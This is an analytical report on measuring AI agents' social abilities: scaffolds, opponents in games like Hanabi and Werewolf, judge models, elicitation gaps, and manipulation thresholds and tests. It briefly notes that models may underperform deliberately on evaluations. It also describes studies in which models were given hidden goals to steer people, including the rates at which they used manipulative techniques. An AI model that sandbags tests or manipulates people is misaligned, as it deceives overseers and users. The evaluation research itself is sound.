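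There is good evidence that training can build on a social skill that a scaffold prompts the model to use. In *Strat-Reasoner*, He, Lai and colleagues (2026) used a template that makes a model write down what the other player intended, what that player expects it to do, what it intends to do itself and what the other player will do next. During training, they rewarded the model for matching the other player's own notes and actual moves. Qwen3-4B's score in a small version of Hanabi rose from 58 to 80 out of 100, while Qwen3-32B, a model eight times its size, scored 73. Qwen3-4B's score also rose from 56 to 69 in a larger version it hadn't trained on.

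Training with the template but without the reward for accurate predictions did not raise the model above the baseline, so asking for the reasoning was not enough on its own. But the reward may not be essential, since MARSHAL, a model of the same size that another group trained through self-play without that reward, scored 77.

It is less clear that training makes the scaffold unnecessary. He and colleagues don't compare their trained model with and without the template. Zhang and colleagues' trained players still wrote out their beliefs and aims during the tests, much as the earlier prompts had required, so their win rates measure the trained model and that scaffold together. The most direct evidence comes from the small Hanabi model that Ramesh and colleagues trained. It scored higher after training, using its own notes, than it had before, using the engine's deductions, although the deductions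 still added about four points after training.

The persuasion studies give mixed evidence. The information prompt was the best of eight for models up to early 2025, but it made GPT-5 less persuasive. Perhaps GPT-5 had already learned a better way to argue and the prompt interfered with it. However, the prompt did not make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less persuasive, and the two studies used different countries, issues and measures. In the newer GPT-4o, by contrast, post-training made the information prompt more useful. Fine-tuning open models on successful conversations was the most direct attempt to put persuasive skill into the model, but it failed.

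A small factorial experiment could settle the question for any particular skill by testing the model before and after training, each time with and without the scaffold. If the trained model alone matches the old model with the scaffold, it has acquired an ability that the scaffold used to provide. If the scaffold then adds nothing to the trained model, that part of the scaffold has become redundant. A model can acquire the ability without making the scaffold redundant, as happened in Hanabi.

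Any estimate of the scaffold's share therefore applies only to a particular generation of models. Evaluators who test a new model only in last year's best scaffold may underestimate it, as they would have underestimated GPT-5 by using the information prompt. If they dismiss part of a score because it came from a planner or a prompt, they may find that the next model does the same thing unaided. They need to test each new model with both the old scaffold and a plain one, and state the reasoning setting.

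## Partners, opponents and judges

An evaluator who tests a new model in both an old scaffold and a plain one must still choose the other players. A coding benchmark gives every agent the same files and bugs, but much of the difficulty of a social task comes from the other players, so replacing them changes the test.

### Why a better agent can leave the score unchanged

In a competitive game, a win rate measures the difference in strength between the two sides. Suppose a planner helps villagers and werewolves equally in Werewolf. With invented figures, the village might win this often:

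| | Plain werewolves | Werewolves with planner |
|---|---|---|
| Plain villagers | 40% | 23% |
| Villagers with planner | 60% | 40% |

An evaluator who gives the planner only to the villagers sees a gain of 20 points. One who gives it to every player sees no change and may wrongly conclude that it does nothing. The figures follow a simple rule:

log-odds of a village win = tilt of the game + strength of the villagers − strength of the werewolves

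The tilt is the advantage that the rules give one side when both are equally strong. Here the tilt is −0.4. The planner adds 0.8 to the strength of any side that has it.

Effects on price can cancel out in the same way. In Anthropic's market, Opus helped sellers and buyers by similar amounts, so giving everyone Opus should barely change the average price. In a cooperative game the gains don't cancel, but copies of one model share habits that an unfamiliar partner may not have.

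### From self-play to cross-play

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents cooperate with partners they have never met. In one of their games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. Either player can instead end the game and take a point or less.

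A pair that has agreed on what the light means scores 10 every time. Strangers can't know whether "on" means cat or dog, so they do best by removing the wall, which guarantees them 5.

Five models each wrote programs that could play both parts. The researchers told them that their programs would have to work with independently written ones. These are the average scores:

| Model | Program with itself | With another program by the same model | With other models' programs |
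|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Average | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Average with a shared instruction | 5.5 | 4.6 | 4.5 |

The programs looked almost perfect in self-play, but with other models' programs they did slightly worse than if Bob had guessed at random. The figures in the middle column are less certain because each comes from only three pairs of programs, so Claude's −7.5 may be partly bad luck.

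The last row matters most for judging scaffolds. It shows the effect of instructing the models to avoid any convention that an equally good one could replace. The instruction lowered scores by about 4 points in self-play but raised them by 5 points with other models' programs. A developer who tested it only in self-play would have rejected it.

The gap between self-play and cross-play depends on the game. In a small card game with two equally good conventions, the programs averaged 9.9 with themselves and 9.5 with other models' programs, because nearly all of them matched letters to numbers in order. The instruction to avoid conventions lowered the cross-play score to 7.1. Models with similar habits can therefore coordinate without agreeing on a convention, and advising them against conventions then makes them coordinate less well.

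Hayler and colleagues also had models play turn by turn without writing a program. Newer models weren't reliably better. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so 6% to 11% of the time, depending on its reasoning setting. Claude Opus 5 never removed it at low reasoning effort but did so 74% of the time at high effort. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was a copy of itself, it almost always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw, so the light gave Bob no information about the animal.

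The results from Hanabi are milder. Ramesh and colleagues put one Grok-3-mini agent into teams of o4-mini agents, using the scaffold in which models keep their own notes. All-Grok-3-mini teams averaged 3.6 points more than all-o4-mini teams, and the mixed teams scored in between. In five-player games, the one Grok-3-mini agent raised the team's score by about 1.7 points. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it covers one pair of models in one scaffold.

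One likely reason for the difference is that a Hanabi hint is always true, so it is useful even without a convention. The scoring may also hide some misunderstandings. Ramesh and colleagues let a team keep its points after losing its last life, but earlier research on coordination scores such a game as zero, as Hayler and colleagues point out. In Hayler and colleagues' own smaller version of Hanabi, with a single life, most failures came from mismatched assumptions, such as a player treating every hinted card as one to play when the partner hadn't meant that.

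### Opponent pools and ratings by role

The usual remedy in competitive games is to test every agent against the same pool of opponents, in every role, and report each role separately. *SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows why the roles matter. In its game, based on *Among Us*, crewmates carry out tasks on a map while hidden impostors sabotage the work and kill crewmates. Players vote on whom to remove but can't talk. In each match of a six-model league, one model controlled all five crewmates and another controlled both impostors.

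The impostors won about 93% of the time, so a typical model that played impostor in 60% of its matches instead of 50% would raise its overall win rate by about nine percentage points. On the smaller map, that is more than the gap between the second-best and the worst model when both roles count equally. The models' ranking also depends on the role. Gemma 3 came last of the six as crew, winning 1.1% of its matches, but third as impostor, winning 93.3%.

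Even a balanced league doesn't give every model the same opponents. GPT-OSS-120B was the best crew by a wide margin, and its own impostors never faced that crew in the league. A fixed, varied pool of opponents from outside the set of models being compared avoids this problem.

Even separate ratings for each role don't isolate social skill. Shindo and colleagues gave every model the same navigation help, but crews lost mostly because they ran out of time to finish their tasks. Their votes identified an impostor about 30% of the time, compared with 33% for random voting. GPT-OSS-120B probably led because it was better at the tasks. In a separate test without impostors, it was the only model to complete them all with the same help.

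Foaster, a company that builds AI agents, applies most of these remedies to Werewolf. Two werewolves face four villagers, one model plays each side, and each pair of models meets ten times with the roles balanced. The company then calculates Elo ratings, the system used in chess, for each role. On the standard Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%. These are the ratings of six of the models:

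| Model | As werewolf | As villager |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1508 | 1476 |
| Kimi K2 | 1168 | 1091 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1163 | 1360 |
| Grok 4 | 1134 | 1312 |
| GPT-5-mini | 1107 | 1239 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1103 | 1273 |

Kimi K2 ranks second of the six as a werewolf and last as a villager, which a single rating would not show. But the first round had seven models, so each played only about 30 games per role, and each rating has a standard error of at least 60 points. The differences among the five weaker werewolves could therefore easily be luck, though GPT-5's lead as a werewolf is much too large to be.

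All the models played through the same agent framework, which gives them tools, has them choose a stance (attack, defence or analysis) before they speak, and records private thoughts beside each public message. This makes the comparison between models fair within that framework, but it leaves unmeasured how much the scaffold matters and whether its effect differs between models. GPT-5 tends to win by imposing rules and demanding evidence, which may suit such a structured debate. Another model might gain more from a belief tracker than GPT-5 would.

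Each side also consists of copies of one model. Foaster describes two GPT-OSS werewolves that gave themselves away by defending themselves in nearly the same words. The company rightly treats this as a weakness of the model, but GPT-OSS might not have had the problem with a different model as its partner. GPT-OSS's low rating therefore reflects both its skill at deception and the effect of having a copy as a partner.

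To measure the scaffold as well, an evaluator would combine every model with every scaffold and test each combination as both villagers and werewolves. The rule given earlier would assign each combination a separate strength for each role. The variance formula can then divide the variance in each role's strengths into model, scaffold and interaction. Five models and four scaffolds make 20 agents, and playing each as villagers against each as werewolves takes 400 pairings. Testing them against three fixed opponents per role takes only 120.

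The cheaper design misses cases where a scaffold helps against some opponents and hurts against others. A single strength rating per role can't represent those cases either, so evaluators should publish the win rate for every pairing as well as the ratings.

### When a language model keeps the score

Many conversations have no winner, so researchers often ask a language model to grade them. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *SOTOPIA*, had agents play characters with private goals, such as selling a car for at least a certain price or persuading a partner to stop texting during calls. GPT-4 then rated each character on seven scales. To check the judge, the researchers had people rate 200 of the conversations and calculated the correlation between the two sets of ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement in pattern and 0 is none:

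| What the judge rated | Characters played by models | Characters played by people |
|---|---|---|
| Achieving the goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material gain | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Effect on the relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Following social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Gaining knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Keeping secrets | 0.22 | not reported |

The judge was useful for rating goals but poor at detecting whether a character had given away a secret, which matters a great deal in a test of manipulation or negotiation. Agreement among the human raters was only 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so part of the judge's apparent error may come from their ratings. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) reports higher correlations for goals, 0.86 when GPT-4 played the character and 0.76 when the small model Mistral-7B did.

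A judge's ratings can correlate strongly with people's even if they are consistently too high, and GPT-4 did tend to give higher ratings than people. If it inflates every agent's rating equally, the ranking doesn't change, but more agents may reach a fixed pass mark. GPT-4 also graded itself in Zhou and colleagues' study, where it was the top-rated model, with 7.6 out of 10 for goals against 6.5 for GPT-3.5. The human ratings showed a similar trend, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the whole lead.

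Evaluators can correct for a judge's overly high ratings by having people rate a random sample of conversations. Suppose the judge gives an agent an average of 7.6 over all its conversations. On the sample, the judge averages 7.5 and people average 6.9. The corrected score is 7.6 − 0.6 = 7.0. Each agent needs its own correction, because a scaffold may change how the agent writes as well as what it achieves. A step that adds polite summaries could raise the judge's ratings without winning any concessions. The risk is greater if a developer trains the model on the judge's ratings, since the model can then learn to write in ways the judge rates highly.

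When a task has a measurable result, such as a price or a vote, evaluators should use that result and keep the judge for what the result doesn't measure.

The partner affects these ratings too. Zhou and colleagues found that weak partners lowered the scores of stronger models. In one conversation, GPT-4 and Llama 2 had to find a mutual friend. Llama 2 kept ignoring GPT-4's questions, even after GPT-4 pointed this out, and both failed.

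### From model opponents to people

Games among models are cheap to run and easy to repeat, so they are a good way to measure what a scaffold adds against known opponents. They are weaker evidence about how an agent will do with people. Hayler and colleagues argue that doing well in their simple games is necessary but not sufficient for reliable coordination in the real world. When the partner is a person, calling it necessary seems too strong. In one of their examples, two Waymo driverless cars met at a narrow passage and got stuck because each tried to let the other go first. The researchers note that the same caution works very well with human drivers, who simply go. A self-play test would therefore have given a low score to caution that works well with people.

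Some skills do seem to carry over. In another of the games, one player shows a card from their own hand to hint at a card in the partner's hand. Models playing turn by turn made much the same choices as people had in an earlier study, including hints that work only by ruling out the alternatives. When models wrote programs to play instead, the programs used rules such as sorting the cards, and none reasoned by elimination. The scaffold therefore affected how humanlike the play was, although no people took part in these games.

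Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 talk with people in 20 difficult scenarios. GPT-4 scored 4.9 for achieving its goal, while the people it dealt with scored 6.0. People who dealt with other people in the same scenarios scored 6.2. When bargaining, GPT-4 sometimes opened with the price it hoped to end up paying, while people started lower. But the researchers chose the scenarios because they were hard for GPT-4, which favours people in the comparison, and GPT-4 is now a very old model.

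GPT-4 was also the only model that interacted with people, so the study can't show whether the ranking among models would hold with human partners. Testing that would require at least two models, each in two scaffolds, with people randomly assigned to the four or more combinations.

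## Estimating what a model could do with a better scaffold

Even with well-chosen opponents, an evaluator can try only a few scaffolds, and someone else may later build a better one. The elicitation gap is the distance between the score an evaluator obtained and the best score anyone could obtain with the same model:

elicitation gap = best obtainable score − score obtained

Nobody can directly observe the best score a model could get. If a model wins 40% of its Werewolf games with a simple scaffold and 55% with a better one, the first result was at least 15 points below the model's best, but another scaffold might reveal a larger gap.

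The gap also depends on who the evaluator assumes is using the model. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. A lone fraudster will get less out of a model than a well-funded agency, so evaluators should state which kind of actor their estimate covers.

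### What a score bounds

An agent's score over enough games is evidence that the model has at least that much ability in that setting. A low score is weaker evidence of inability, because a bad prompt or a strict parser may have caused the losses, or the model may have underperformed deliberately. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on AI and cyberattacks, treats the results of developers' own tests as lower bounds, because an outsider with a better scaffold or more computing power can exceed them.

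The bound applies to the whole agent, so it overstates the model's ability when other code produced the result. For example, GRAIL's Avalon wins with its smallest model are almost no evidence of how well that model reads other players.

METR treats its benchmark results as rough upper bounds because, as it explains in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, agents tend to do better on its software tasks than in messier real work. A better scaffold could still raise the score on the same test, even if that score could exaggerate what the agent would achieve outside the test. METR's experience with software may not apply to persuasion, where a test lasts minutes and a real campaign could last months.

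### Measuring the gap in computing power

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, looked for a common unit for improvements on different tests. Their compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement. It takes four steps to calculate:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computation *C*, without the improvement.
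2. Measure its score with the improvement.
3. Estimate the computation *C′* that a model would need to reach the second score without the improvement.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

One of Davidson and colleagues' examples is LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible solutions, tests them and reflects on failures. On a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS did better than GPT-4 with a few worked examples in its prompt. They estimated that training GPT-4 took ten times as much computation as training GPT-3.5, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training computation. LATS also made running the model on each problem about 80 times as expensive.

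The figure depends heavily on the task. Training one model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine improved its results on factual and mathematical questions by more than a 20-fold increase in computation would have, but didn't improve its translation. The method doesn't work when the model can't do the task at all without a scaffold, so Davidson and colleagues give no figure for many agents.

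Another weakness of compute-equivalent gain is that it can be enormous for a prompt with only a modest effect if extra pretraining barely improves the skill. In the large British persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, ten times more computation in pretraining added 1.59 points of persuasion, and the best prompt added 2.29 points. The prompt's compute-equivalent gain was therefore 10^(2.29/1.59), or about 28. Among commercial models alone, the estimated effect of ten times more computation was only 0.32 points, which gives a gain of about 14 million.

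### A forecast that the models overtook

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, measured the gap in percentage points and tried to predict it. They ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in that scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

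Their forecast had two steps. They fitted a straight line from a model's release date to its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from that rating to the benchmark score. The low-elicitation forecast used only results from their simple scaffold, and the high-elicitation forecast added the best public results. They made the same forecasts for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges:

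| Forecast | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score, January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench score, January 2026 | 55% | 66% |
| SWE-bench Verified reaches 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench reaches 90% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

The low-elicitation forecast for SWE-bench was much too low. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes a run of current models in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold with only a command line. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%. Anthropic reported 80.9% for the same model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner*. The forecast implied a 33-point gap between simple and strong scaffolds, but these two scores are about 4 points apart.

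On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard, ten models had passed 90% in the minimal scaffold by September 2026, 16 months before the low-elicitation date. Claude Opus 5 led with 97%. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.7 96% on a 35-challenge subset of Cybench, about six months before the high-elicitation date for 90%.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method didn't account for reasoning models, which is probably a large part of the explanation. Their simple scaffold also stopped after 50 messages, which may have held some models back.

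A more elaborate scaffold doesn't always produce a higher score. On the Vals AI leaderboard, GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of the tasks in the minimal scaffold and 76.4% in Codex. But it spent less than two minutes per task in Codex, compared with about seven in the minimal scaffold, and cost half as much, so the lower score may be due to Codex stopping sooner. "High elicitation" should therefore mean the best score found with any scaffold.

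The gap is not closing everywhere. SWE-bench Verified became easy for the best models, but Starace still found large differences between scaffolds on hard web research in 2026.

### Four scores for a social test

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a capability claim is only about one test configuration if it leaves out how the evaluators elicited the ability. Publishing several scores for each model, and naming the scaffold used for each, would address this. The SWE-bench team already keeps one list for complete systems of any design and another, called Bash Only, for models in a minimal scaffold. The Bash Only maintainers deliberately don't tune that scaffold to raise scores.

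A social test could report four scores:

- **Minimal scaffold.** The model gets the rules, the current state and the legal moves, and code reads its answer. This shows what the model does with little help.
- **Shared standard scaffold.** Every model gets the same memory, advice and retries. This is the score for ranking models.
- **Best scaffold found.** The evaluator searches for the highest score and states the search budget: how many scaffolds, how many tokens and how many hours of work. This is the best available estimate of what the model could do in other hands.
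- **Agent with an outside solver.** This covers agents in which separate code infers roles, plans moves or picks messages. It shows what the complete agent can do.

Some scaffolds are hard to classify. When a model writes 12 messages, the result belongs with the best scaffolds found if the model picks one itself, but with the outside solvers if a separately trained reward model picks. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, proposes that evaluators record choices like this on an "Evaluation Card", first stating what a higher score should mean.

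Ramesh and colleagues' Hanabi scores for Grok-3-mini can fill all four lines. They come from ten runs of one five-player deal with each prompt:

| Line | Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | SPIN-Bench without deductions or the discard pile | 14.2 |
| Shared standard | Watson, which all 17 models used | 12.2 |
| Best found | SPIN-Bench without deductions | 15.4 |
| With an outside solver | Sherlock, with the game engine's deductions | 16.1 |

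If these averages are right, someone who had tested only Watson would have underestimated the model by at least 3.2 points. The averages may be wrong, because ten runs is a small sample and 15.4 is the best result from only three prompts, chosen and scored on the same deal.

### Unequal effort across models

A developer usually works harder on its own model than on a competitor's. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* shows how much this can affect a comparison:

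| Model | Shared terminal scaffold | Codex | Developer's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not tested | 53.4% |

Claude leads GPT-5.4 by about 6 points in the shared scaffold but trails it by about 4 in the developers' own figures. Claude also scored higher in the shared scaffold than in Anthropic's own report, so a developer's figure isn't necessarily the highest available for its model.

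Independent evaluators have the same problem. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon paper and less on the others. Evaluators can reduce the problem by giving every model the same search budget and publishing the effort spent on each. The comparison still won't be perfectly fair, because an engineer may know one company's models better than another's.

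### Tuning a scaffold on the test

The error from picking the luckiest scaffold grows with the number of scaffolds tried. In the earlier Werewolf example, the top scorer among four equally good scaffolds scored about four points too high. With 20 scaffolds, the error would be nearly eight points.

METR's "composite" agent is an extreme case that combines the best result any agent achieved on each task. METR used it to find out how long a time horizon its tasks could measure. The composite's time horizon was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR warns that this estimate is biased upwards, because choosing the best result for each task afterwards favors lucky runs. METR doesn't think anyone could build an agent that comes close to the composite's performance with one attempt per task.

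In social games, a developer can also tune a planner to the habits of particular opponents. The evaluator should therefore use new opponents as well as new deals in the games held out for the final score. UK AISI's protocol also calls for a suitable baseline, a pilot study and precautions against leaked test data, and its researchers report failed attempts as well as successful ones.

Starace registered a plan to run agents on GAIA's held-out test questions but didn't carry it out, so Starace's results come from questions with public answers.

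### Stopping the search too early

METR's checks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max are a good example of how to test whether a model could do better with more tokens or a different scaffold. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried two other scaffolds, Codex and a simple one that condenses old context, and both seemed to do worse than its own. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR didn't verify that assurance, and it couldn't run all the scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. The checks make it unlikely that more tokens or a familiar scaffold would have improved performance much, but they can't rule out a large gain from a design that nobody tried.

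A search should also include settings that use less compute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 first reported that Fable did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at maximum reasoning effort. A correction two days later changed this to high effort, a lower setting.

Evaluators could publish the best held-out score after trying 5, 10 and 20 scaffolds. If the score is still rising at 20, the search stopped too soon. If it has levelled off, trying more scaffolds of that kind would probably raise it only a little.

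Not every test needs a long search for a better scaffold. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a set of recommendations for AI developers, accepts weak elicitation as long as the developer is running the full evaluation well by the time a model reaches a dangerous level. This is sensible when a model is far below that level, but judging whether it is far enough below requires some idea of how much better elicitation would probably improve the result. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer for the same reason, so that protections begin before measured ability becomes dangerous.

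Many evaluations report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If a persuasive message works on 5% of people, sending it to 30 people will persuade at least one about 79% of the time. That is the right measure for a fraudster who writes to 30 strangers and needs one victim, but not for a negotiator who has a single counterpart and can't start again.

### What companies disclose

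The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, compares what developers reveal about elicitation in their tests for dangerous capabilities. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no information for five of eight companies. In its summer 2026 index, it found none for four of nine:

| Company | November 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Extra computation, scaffolds, tools, revised prompts, helpful-only models | Extra computation, scaffolds with tools, helpful-only models |
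| OpenAI | Repeated attempts, tools, and other methods without saying where it used them | Repeated attempts, scaffolds with tools, reduced-refusal models, open-ended probing |
| Google DeepMind | Scaffolds, tools, repeated attempts, prompt engineering | Extra computation, scaffolds with tools, multi-turn prompting |
| Meta | Nothing | Repeated attempts, scaffolds with tools, context management, helpful-only models |
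| xAI | Nothing | Models with safeguards removed |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | Nothing | Nothing |
| Mistral | Not included | Nothing |

A helpful-only model is a version trained to follow instructions, including harmful ones. Using one keeps evaluators from mistaking a refusal for a lack of ability.

More companies now disclose something, and Meta has changed the most. But a list of techniques doesn't show how hard a company searched for a better scaffold. The summer index gives the number of attempts for some tests, but not how many scaffolds a company tried or how long its engineers worked on them. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the institute had to take many details from a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that companies do too little to bring out their models' abilities and share too little for outsiders to tell how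 much they underestimate them. The index supports the complaint about disclosure, but it can't show how large the underestimates are.

Companies can disclose more without revealing anything dangerous. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* announcement says that, for a customer-service test with airline and retail tasks, the company added a prompt encouraging the model to write down its thoughts and raised the step limit from 30 to 100. It also says that most runs took fewer than 30 steps and only one took more than 50, so readers can tell that the higher limit affected few runs. The announcement would be even more useful if it included the score under the old prompt.

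Newer documents are more explicit that ability depends on the set-up, but they still leave out details. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws "with the right tools and access". This wording correctly attributes the ability to the model and its tools together, but an outsider would need to know which tools the model had in order to check the claim.

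For manipulation, the summer index lists the use of helpful-only models at Anthropic and Meta and multi-turn conversations at Google DeepMind, but no search for a better scaffold at any company. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the helpful-only version was well below the ability needed to run an influence campaign on its own, and that the normal version kept refusing. Testing both versions separates ability from willingness. The result is more reassuring the further below that level the model scored and the harder Anthropic tried to raise the score.

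## Thresholds for manipulation and other dangerous capabilities

A model's margin below a dangerous level depends on where the company sets the threshold and which agent it tests. A model's weights can't persuade anyone without at least a prompt, so every capability threshold applies to a model with some scaffold, even if the scaffold isn't mentioned. A developer or regulator can apply the threshold to the model with a minimal scaffold, to the product customers use, or to any system someone could build on the model.

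### A worked decision

Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that shifts opinions by more than 10 points on a 0–100 scale. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, one set of models scored below that limit with the basic prompt (8.34 points) and above it with the information prompt (10.60 points).

| What the limit applies to | Score that counts | Decision |
|---|---|---|
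| The model in a minimal scaffold | 8.34 | No extra safeguards |
| A product with a fixed basic prompt | 8.34, or less if the product refuses some requests | No extra safeguards |
| A product that lets customers write the prompt | At least 10.60 | Extra safeguards |
| Any system someone could build | At least 10.60, probably more | Extra safeguards |

If a threshold applies to products, a company that sells both a chatbot and direct access to the model behind it would need a separate score for each. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), Grok 4.20 runs in two modes, one of them with a single agent, so the same weights could exceed the threshold in one mode but not in the other.

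The regulator can't solve the problem by making the information prompt the official test, because that prompt made GPT-5 less persuasive. The regulator has to base the rule on the best score found and decide whether a model counts as over the limit when the measurement is too uncertain to tell. If the 10.60 had a standard error of half a point (another invented figure), its 95% interval would run from 9.6 to 11.6, so the true effect could be on either side of the limit.

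### The rules in late 2026

The EU's AI Act places obligations on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. They can meet these obligations by following a voluntary code of practice, which includes the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Code lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, and Appendix 3.2 calls for state-of-the-art elicitation techniques, such as scaffolding.

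The chapter covers models and leaves AI systems to other rules, but companies that sign it agree to assess more than the bare model. Their assessments should include, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system's architecture, other software that may contain the model, and the computing power available when it runs. The duty therefore applies to the model, but the relevant score is that of the agents people are likely to build on it. Companies can easily foresee agents with memory, a good prompt and several drafts per message, though a planner built for one kind of negotiation may be harder to foresee.

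Google DeepMind introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current wording is in version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which was still the newest edition in late September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and, as a result, could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Google sets no numerical cutoff and calls the threshold exploratory because research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage.

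Google's position on scaffolds is close to the Code's. It aims to test with suitable scaffolding and computing power, so that the results also cover systems people will probably build with the model. It acknowledges that outsiders may try much harder to bring out a dangerous ability than it does in testing, except in AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does.

Google treats the scaffold's contribution as a reason for less protection at one threshold, which covers speeding up AI research. It expects the speed-up to come from models built into workflows, so stolen weights would be less valuable on their own and the most expensive security would be harder to justify. That reasoning works only if the rest of the system is hard to copy. It would be weak if applied to manipulation, because a thief could add a persuasive prompt in minutes.

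Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a chapter of about 15 pages on harmful manipulation. Most of the chapter covers the assessment against the threshold, and elicitation has a separate heading.

Other developers disagree about whether manipulation belongs in such a framework. xAI assesses it alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), lists persuasion and manipulation among seven areas of critical risk. OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion, but the company dropped the category in April 2025 and chose to address it through its usage policies and rules for model behavior. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 covers influence campaigns.

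### How DeepMind tests for manipulation

In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers published the methods behind their manipulation results for Gemini 3 Pro in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They define manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. They measured efficacy (how much people's beliefs and actions change) separately from propensity (how often the model uses manipulative techniques).

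The study had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Each considered either a public policy, how to divide an investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements to choose. Participants gave their view, then either chatted with the model for at least five exchanges or read cards that favoured one option. Afterwards they gave their view again and decided whether to act on it, for example by giving up part of their bonus. The researchers had invented the funds, the supplements and the charities.

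Two versions of the system prompt each gave the model a hidden goal, such as steering the person towards the risky fund. One told it to use specific manipulative techniques. The other let it choose its method but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. The table shows the percentage of people who switched sides, among those who initially opposed the option that the model or the cards favoured. The percentages come from the paper's counts.

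| Subject | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Finance | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Health | 46 | 41 | 55 |

On policy and finance, the model changed far more minds than the cards did, and the instruction to manipulate made no significant difference. On health, the model did about 6 points worse than the cards with one prompt, although that gap could be chance, and about 9 points better with the other. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in caution about health made its conversation duller, and participants did find it more repetitive on health. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

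Actions changed less than opinions. On finance, 52% of people who read the cards put bonus money into their chosen investment, compared with 60% and 62% in the two groups that talked to the model. On policy, the model made people more willing to sign a petition, but its effect on donations wasn't significant. On health, it had no significant effect on either action measured. Google's threshold requires a change in both beliefs and behaviour, so a test that measures only opinions could overstate how close a model is to the threshold.

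The model's propensity to manipulate did depend on the prompt. In the policy conversations, 8.8% of its replies contained a manipulative technique when it had only the hidden goal, and 30.3% did when the prompt asked for manipulation. This increase brought no detectable gain in persuasion. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of opinion, and blaming other groups with more. These correlations may not be causal, since a model may turn to fear when it is already failing to persuade. The counts are also uncertain, because they come from a language model that was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones.

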